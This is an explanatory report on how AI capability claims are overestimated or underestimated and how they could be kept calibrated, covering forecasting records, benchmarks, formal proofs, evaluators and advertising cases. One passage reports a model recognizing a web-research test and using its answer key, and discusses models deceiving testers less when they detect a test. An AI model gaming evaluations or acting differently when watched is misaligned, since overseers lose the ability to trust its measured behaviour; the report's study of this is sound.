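People who forecast AI progress have repeatedly guessed too low. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters expected the best model to reach 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the second year of the experiment machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other subjects, still guessed too low.

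A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what later happened on four measures of AI progress, and subject experts 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same people overestimated green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50. So they weren't simply pessimistic about new technology. But the four AI results all depend on the same rapid progress, so as evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, they are closer to one case than to four.

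By 2025, at least one group had become much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI:

| Result at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
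| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts were about 6.6 points too low on average. That error is modest, but its direction is surprising because half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The revenue error is harder to dismiss. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused some of it, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting the figure would have raised a typical optimistic forecast to only about $19 billion.

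Outside experts also expected AI to speed up research less than METR later found it had at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate of about two times has wide error bars, but the top of Greenblatt's prediction is still near the bottom of METR's range.

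These experts had good reason to discount what developers said about themselves. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra argues that this is compatible with the company improving its models only twice as fast, although the gap makes the staff's figure look like another overestimate. Computing power also drives progress, so she estimates that doubling the overall pace requires software ideas to arrive two to three times as fast. If new ideas depend equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, tripling their rate with the same computing power takes nine times the work, because √9 = 3. She raises this to about ten times because ideas become harder to find. Her assumptions are rough, and so were the polls, which staff answered with emoji. Still, the calculation shows that a smaller gain in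 the final product doesn't refute a large claim about people's work.

The forecasting record mostly concerns systems that didn't exist yet, so it doesn't show that people underestimate systems that already exist. Inflated scores may also explain some of the errors, because a forecaster who correctly predicted a model's skill would look too pessimistic if leaked answers raised the model's score.

### Reliability now and capability later

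These findings suggest that people overrate how reliable present systems are while underrating what future ones will be able to do. The same person can make both errors. A manager who watches an agent finish a day's work may expect it to do so every time, and may also assume that it will be years before any system can do the tasks this one failed.

METR's "time horizon" illustrates the gap between capability and reliability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was about 12 hours. METR also publishes the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 1 hour 10 minutes for the same model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that this 80% horizon is always much shorter. A buyer who heard "12 hours" and handed over a day's work unchecked would have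 badly overestimated the model, though a forecaster a few years earlier might well have thought 12 hours absurdly high.

The 12-hour figure was uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on what it could do. The test's tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, while many real tasks depend on other people or on working out what needs doing. The figure could therefore be too low for self-contained tasks and too high for these real ones.

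The distinction has exceptions in both directions. Some predictions about the future were too high. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, and Elon Musk was too optimistic in November 2025 when he expected Tesla to let drivers text within a month or two. Anthropic's August report, on the other hand, understated something that was already happening.

The kind of task seems to matter as well as the date. Underestimates are most common for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, where developers can train models quickly. Musk's forecast concerned public roads, where rare events decide the outcome. But AI can also improve quickly at real work. When an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his job in February 2026, AI failed all of his tasks, and by October the best models were scoring 65% on a broader set. The revenue figures also suggest that customers found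 more use for AI in 2025 than enthusiasts had predicted. "Too much trust now, too little expected later" fairly summarizes the evidence for language models since 2021, but it fits driving much less well.

### What each error costs

Qi and Wang model a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each AI-assisted project. In a simplified example that shows their main result, the worker has 40 hours a week. Checking the AI's draft thoroughly takes two hours and gives a good result 90% of the time. Skimming takes one hour and leaves the AI's own success rate unchanged. Thorough checking therefore yields 18 good projects a week, and skimming yields more only if the AI alone succeeds over 45% of the time.

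| AI alone succeeds | Worker believes | Worker's choice | Good projects | Bad projects | Most good projects possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Checks | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| 30% | 60% | Skims | 12 | 28 | 18 |
| 60% | 30% | Checks | 18 | 2 | 24 |

In the first two rows, the worker thinks the AI is twice as good as it is. When the AI improves from 20% to 30%, the worker stops checking and output falls by a third. Qi and Wang call this a scaling paradox. In their model it happens only when people overrate the AI. Improvements still help when people underrate it, but more slowly.

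The worker in the last row, who underrates the AI, also loses six good projects. If bad projects are harmless, overrating and underrating are equally bad. If every bad project reaches a customer, overrating is much worse, because it lets through 28 bad projects instead of two.

Rejecting a good tool can still mean losing large benefits. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% without increasing missed cancers. A screening programme that rejected the software because older products had disappointed would lose that saving. A city that kept out Waymo's cars on general principle would miss a large reduction in injury crashes.

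Underrating a dangerous ability can leave people unprepared for it. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were right to act on the higher estimate. Whether it is safer to underestimate or overestimate a model depends on the decision. A hospital should lean toward underestimating a model it relies on to catch sepsis, while a developer should lean toward overestimating what a criminal could do with one.

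### What would settle the question

Existing evidence mixes different systems, judges and dates. To find out whether early estimates are too high on balance, researchers would need to sample launch claims before anyone knew the outcomes. They could list every measurable claim that a fixed group of companies made in, say, three months, draw some at random, and write down in advance how they would measure each one. Later they would test the same version of each system in actual use and record how far each claim was too high or too low. They would also ask buyers at launch what success rate they expected, since a claim can be inflated without anyone believing it.

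If researchers also ran a new test of the kind the seller used, they would have all four numbers in the formula at the start. They could then tell whether an overestimate came from selected evidence, harder conditions or too small a discount.

If the errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, a sample of about 70 independent claims would give an 80% chance of detecting an average overestimate of 5 points. Missing results are a bigger problem than sample size, because sellers may withdraw their weakest products or refuse access. Suppose researchers draw 100 claims but can check only 70, which are overestimates of 5 points on average. The other 30 would have to be underestimates of nearly 12 points on average to cancel this out. Publishing the full list of claims at the start would let readers make that calculation.

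The answer would also depend on how researchers weight the claims. If ten obscure products made inflated claims and one popular assistant made a modest one, the average overestimate would be high per product but perhaps low per user. Researchers would have to repeat the study as claims and buyers changed, because a sample from 2026 would describe only that year.

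## How capability claims could be kept calibrated

Calibration starts with launch claims that are specific enough for an outsider to test and prove wrong. "Our assistant handles refunds automatically" fits almost any success rate, so no test could show that it overstates the assistant's ability.

### What a checkable claim contains

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" for systems already in use. Evaluators start from the claim and ask what evidence would support it, instead of starting from whatever data the system produces. They then specify the ability being claimed, the number of miles, patients or tasks in which a failure could have occurred, the conditions of use, how they recorded failures, and who had access to the data. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that it makes claims more accurate, but most of it applies equally well to claims made at launch.

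The table rewrites the refund claim in this form, using invented results.

| Part of the claim | Calibrated version | What a reader might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 3.2, with the vendor's standard settings and tools | Every later release does as well |
| Task | Paying the refund that the shop's policy requires and recording it correctly | The assistant also handles exchanges and complaints |
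| Population | Requests in English, drawn at random from those three British clothing shops received in August 2026 | Any shop will get the same result |
| Human role | No employee stepped in, and two people checked each result afterwards | Staff corrected mistakes along the way, or nobody checked |
| Trials | 500 requests, with one attempt at each | "80%" means four out of five |
| Result | 400 correct, or 80% (95% interval 76% to 83%) | The true rate is exactly 80% |
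| Known failures | Orders paid for partly with a gift card; in 12 cases, the assistant reported a refund it had not made | Failures are random and easy to notice |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the underlying model | The claim stays true |

Few customers will read eight lines, so the vendor also needs a short version, such as "Completed 80% of 500 clothing refunds without help, September 2026". The number of trials and the date have to be in the same sentence as the percentage, or they can get separated from it, as Google's disclosures did from its Gemini video.

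An expiry date on a capability claim helps prevent people from relying on it after it has become too low because the system improved, or too high because the system's inputs changed. The right period depends on how fast the system and its inputs change. A hospital might reasonably rely on a test of an unchanged sepsis model for longer than a software firm relies on a test of an agent.

Some language models also behave differently when they recognize a test. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had found and used the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by how well they hold up when a model recognizes a test. If a model did something in a test, the claim that it can do it still holds. A claim about how often it does so is weaker, and a claim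 that bad behaviour is rare may be false. For example, suppose a model deceives its testers in 5% of cases, below a limit of 10%. If recognizing the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%.

Averaging results from tests and ordinary use can hide a difference between them, even when evaluators run more tests. A model that always succeeds in tests and never in ordinary use has the same average, over equal numbers of each, as one that succeeds half the time in both. Vishwarupe and colleagues want evaluators to report the two results separately. This is good advice when evaluators can imitate ordinary use convincingly, but some tasks exist only as tests and have no ordinary use to imitate.

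### Scoring claims against results

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how well stated probabilities match what happens. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A lower score is better.

Suppose a maker says that its system succeeds 95% of the time, but it really succeeds 70% of the time. Each success adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and each failure adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The average is:

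0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725

If the maker had said 70%, the average would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For a claimed rate *c* and a true rate *p*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

The first term depends only on the system, and the second is the square of the overestimate. The maker therefore gets its best expected score by stating the true rate. Understating the rate doesn't help either, since a claim of 45% would also score 0.2725.

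Anyone comparing makers should use only the second term, because the full score also rewards having a better product. A company whose system succeeds 95% of the time but which claims 85% scores 0.0575, much better than the 0.21 of the company that correctly said 70%, even though the 70% claim was more accurate.

A good calibration score matters little to a seller if exaggeration brings in more money. Suppose each percentage point added to a claimed success rate brings in $10,000 in sales, and under the contract the seller must pay a fine of $1,000 times the square of its overestimate in points. The seller does best by overstating the rate by 5 points, which brings in $50,000 and costs $25,000 in fines. Doubling the fine would only halve the exaggeration. But buyers who knew the sales gain and the fine could correct for the exaggeration by subtracting the same number of points from every claim.

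A public register of past claims and results would let buyers estimate that discount even without fines. Suppose claims across an industry are 5 points too high on average, company averages vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, and a single claim varies around its company's average with a standard deviation of 10. If a company's last four claims were 15 points too high on average, the formula that corrects for the optimizer's curse gives its record a weight of 36 / (36 + 100/4), or 0.59. The expected overestimate is then 5 + 0.59 × (15 − 5), or about 11 points, so a buyer should read the company's next claim of 90% as about 79%. If the company had sixteen past claims that were also 15 points too high on average, the discount would rise to 13.5 points.

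The register has to list each claim when the company makes it and keep the claims that nobody tested. Otherwise a company could keep a good record by withdrawing products that disappointed people. Even with these rules, a company with a bad record could launch its next product under a new name and get the industry's discount of 5 points instead of its own 11. It could also add 11 points to its next claim to cancel the discount, though this would make its record worse in the following round.

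### Claims that cover every input

Developers can make stronger claims about some software by proving them mathematically. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

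According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 fuzz-test programs would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could only ever cover a tiny fraction of them. A separate program called Rocq checked every proof, so readers don't have to trust Claude's reasoning. The claim needs no uncertainty interval, and it holds for whatever inputs are common in practice, as long as they are under the limit.

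A headline saying that Claude had proved 123 libraries free of bugs would overstate the result, even though the proofs are correct. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The proofs also assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a Linux system that behaves as described. They don't cover a phone that runs the same library on a different processor. Claude also fixed bugs in some libraries, and a proof about a repaired library doesn't cover copies without the repair.

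*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains two ways a valid proof can mislead. The mathematical model may not match the real program, or the property proved may not be what anyone wanted. In one test the paper describes, researchers gave an AI tool the deliberately false step that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool restated it with *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the restatement made the false step provable. Another study the paper cites found that 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements passed the computer's checks for form, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Someone who took the first figure as the success rate would have overestimated the agent by 29 percentage points.

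Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if customers think expert review is necessary, but their examples are convincing. Anthropic's project avoided some of the danger by working on compiled programs instead of an AI's paraphrase of the source code, and by taking the expected outcomes from existing tests.

Proofs can't replace trials for most AI systems, because nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of a good summary or an early case of sepsis. Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around an AI system. A shop could prove that its payment program never issues a refund above £200, whatever request the AI assistant sends.

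### Publishing the results and the plan

Developers usually publish one score per benchmark without releasing the individual answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should publish each question, along with the test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

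Results for individual tasks can show whether a small lead is real. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 390. If A alone solved 30 tasks and B alone solved 20, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 20% of the time. If A solved everything that B did and ten tasks more, the chance would be 0.2%. The published scores would be 80% and 78% in both cases. A firm can also use the individual results to calculate a score for the tasks that resemble its own work.

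The main objection to publishing benchmark questions is contamination, since the questions can end up in the next model's training data. Developers could publish only the scores, but then buyers couldn't tell which tasks resemble theirs, and outsiders couldn't find flawed questions. A reasonable compromise is to publish everything about a question once it is retired from the benchmark. Buyers would get the details late, but researchers could still check whether people had interpreted past scores correctly.

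Preregistration addresses selective reporting. Before running a test, an evaluator publishes the version, tasks, scoring rule and number of attempts, and reports the result whatever it is. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American heart-disease trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit in their main outcome, compared with two of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other practices also changed around 2000, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

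A developer can get round a preregistration rule by testing privately and registering only the tests it expects to pass. An outside evaluator can prevent this by choosing fresh tasks after the developer has registered its plan. Preregistration is also awkward for a product that changes every week, because the registered version may be out of date before the test ends.

### Watching systems after sale

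A certifier can also approve a system in stages, starting with a few users and allowing more as evidence accumulates. This works only if someone keeps checking the system's accuracy. Suppose a clinic buys a tool with a claimed accuracy of 90%. Each month, staff check 100 randomly chosen cases and investigate if they find 17 or more errors. If the claim is correct, they will have a false alarm in about 2% of months, or about once every four years. If accuracy falls to 80%, they have an 81% chance of noticing in the first month and a 96% chance of noticing within two.

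Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device when it approves the device itself. The agency issued its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong, and can then make those changes without a new application. Hospitals get improvements sooner, and each new version has to pass a test that the manufacturer chose before seeing the results. However, the manufacturer runs the tests itself, and the plan covers only the changes that the manufacturer foresaw.

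The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices and hiring tools, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. They must also collect data on how the system performs throughout its life. These duties were originally to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A stated accuracy figure will help buyers only if the maker also says whom or what the system was tested on and what part people played. Otherwise, Workado could have met the requirement to state accuracy by citing the 98.3% from its tests on academic writing.

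For cars, the most useful addition to the federal crash reports would be mileage. In the letter that Senator Markey's office published, the two senators also asked NHTSA to collect reports of failures that don't cause a crash, such as blocking an ambulance, stopping suddenly or passing a school bus illegally. These happen more often than serious crashes, so a regulator could see a change in their rate sooner. NHTSA doesn't require companies to have anyone verify the safety statistics they advertise.

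California's experience shows that mileage alone isn't enough. Under its earlier rules, companies testing self-driving cars reported how often the system disengaged and how many miles the cars had driven. As Lin and colleagues explain, outsiders couldn't use the reports to rank the companies, because each chose its own routes and vehicles and some tested partly in other states or in simulation. A company could lower its disengagement rate by choosing easier streets. Reports therefore need to break the miles down by road and conditions. Companies object that competitors could learn from this, but a regulator could publish broad categories and keep the rest confidential. Lin and colleagues also advise deciding what to record before launch, since nobody can recover data that the system never logged.

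### Making sellers pay for failures

A vendor that has to pay when its product fails has a reason to find out how often that happens. Suppose a vendor charges $20 per task, claims a 95% success rate and promises $100 for every failure. If the claim is true, the vendor expects to pay out an average of $5 per task and keep $15. If the true rate is 70%, it pays out an average of $30 and loses $10. A buyer can therefore judge the claim partly by whether the vendor is willing to make the promise.

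Courts impose a similar cost after serious accidents. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* mentions a $243 million judgment in a case where Tesla was partly liable for a fatal crash with Enhanced Autopilot switched on. A judgment that large gives any carmaker a reason to be careful about what drivers believe. But lawsuits take years, and they work poorly when the victim can't identify the cause. For example, a patient with sepsis may never learn that the hospital had an alarm that failed to go off.

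Insurers can react sooner by charging more for systems they consider risky. Their premiums are useful evidence because an insurer loses money if it accepts an inflated claim about a system's capabilities. In early deployment, though, the insurer has little claims history and may have to rely on the maker's figures. A large company can also insure itself, while a small one may have to pay a high premium just because nobody has measured its product yet.

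### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't check most claims about a developer's newest models, because the developer holds the evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outside evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, without publishing information that is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. Anthropic adds that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

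Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. The METR employees may publish what they find, and Anthropic can't veto it. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides which passages fall into them.

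OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Reviewers who can read private evidence can make more informative public claims. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up in its research below a factor of two, but METR, which had also read the private version, suggested "roughly two". In its November assessment, METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Most of the key evidence stayed private, though, and Brinsa complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert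 might have read it differently.

A committee of the British Parliament soon ran into the same limit. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request is a sensible test of the company's reasoning, because competitors would learn nothing from a copy that only the committee read, unless it leaked.

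Access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She also warned that testing only the model may miss the effect of the surrounding software, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

Both companies also use METR, so a mistake in its methods could affect judgements about two leading developers at once. A public register of METR's conclusions could show readers how often it had been right. Evaluators also need money that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies they assess. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

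### Tesla's product names in California

Nearly all drivers know the product's name, but most will never read an evaluator's report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, spent years trying to get Tesla to change two product names.

From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then, and the DMV says they still can't. In November 2023, the DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences, alleging that the advertising was misleading. Tesla later replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept "Autopilot".

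An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. In November, the judge concluded that both names were misleading and violated state law, and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. On 16 December, California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the department had accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturer licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". If Tesla did nothing, the DMV would suspend its dealer licence for 30 days.

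California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026) reported that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. The company therefore kept both licences without interruption.

Tesla nevertheless sued the DMV to overturn the decision. According to heise, Tesla says the department unfairly portrayed it as a fraud and presented no evidence that any Californian consumer had been confused. It also argues that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that they require supervision. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so the DMV's decision still stands.

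Tesla's argument about warnings is weak, because many regular Autopilot users in the IIHS survey were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving despite the warnings. Its argument about evidence is stronger, because the survey couldn't separate the effect of the name "Autopilot" from other influences. A regulator could cheaply run an experiment to isolate the name's effect.

The case also shows how slowly rules on wording can work. Almost five years passed between the 2021 advertisements and the DMV's confirmation that Tesla had complied. People who bought cars in the meantime may still believe what the old name suggested, and the DMV's announcements don't mention any duty to write to them.

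### Advertising law in Britain and elsewhere in the United States

Britain has set the rule in advance. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve words and symbols for vehicles the government has authorized as self-driving. A company that uses a reserved term to market any other car to British drivers commits an offence. In 2025, the government consulted on reserving terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" and said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

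A list of reserved words is easy to enforce because a prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone misunderstood them, but companies can easily avoid it by inventing a new word. The Act therefore creates a second, broader offence covering marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether a car can safely drive itself without their attention. Under that offence, prosecutors would face the same evidentiary question that Tesla has raised in California.

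American consumer law covers claims about every kind of AI product, but regulators usually enforce it after a company has made its claim. Workado's settlement with the FTC bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detector without reliable evidence. In 2024, the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

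States can also challenge accuracy claims. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital patients' records, over its claim that severe errors occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases. The company denied wrongdoing. By the rule of three, it would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support that figure. A regulator can do this calculation quickly from the claimed error rate alone.

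### Which errors each remedy corrects

These remedies mostly work on different people's errors, and people can get round all of them.

| Remedy | Whose estimates it corrects | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific claims in a public register | Buyers', and makers' if a bad record costs them sales | Keep claims vague or change the company's name |
| Results for each test question | Buyers' and certifiers' | Train the next model on the published questions |
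| Preregistered tests | Makers' and certifiers' | Test privately first |
| Monitoring after sale | Certifiers' and buyers' | Record fewer failures |
| Liability and insurance | Makers' | Make customers accept the risk in the contract |
| Embedded evaluators | Makers' and certifiers' | Redact the evidence |
| Rules on names and advertising | Users' | Imply the claim in a video or an executive's remarks |

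None of these measures would have done much for the programmers in METR's first trial, who misjudged how much time AI was saving them. They could make this mistake without being misled by a seller. A firm can correct this kind of error only by timing similar tasks with and without the tool.

Evaluation costs are a greater burden for small companies than for large ones. A $200,000 evaluation takes 0.02% of annual revenue at a company with $1 billion in revenue, but 20% at a company with $1 million. If every product needed an evaluation like this, large firms would have fewer competitors, including some with better products. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring less evidence for products with few users or little potential for harm, and by paying for shared tests that any developer can enter. Testing also delays all systems, including good ones.

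Penalties for inaccurate numbers may also persuade companies to stop publishing numbers. Workado got into trouble for claiming 98.3% accuracy. A competitor that advertised a "highly accurate" detector would have been harder to challenge, even if its product were worse. If regulators punish only precise claims that turn out to be false, buyers could end up with less information.

Large buyers can counter inflated claims without a new law. A hospital group or government department can refuse to consider any product whose seller won't state a success rate, the conditions it applies to and the date it expires. The contract can require the seller to pay if the product misses that rate. The buyer can then publish its measurements for smaller buyers that lack the staff to run their own tests.
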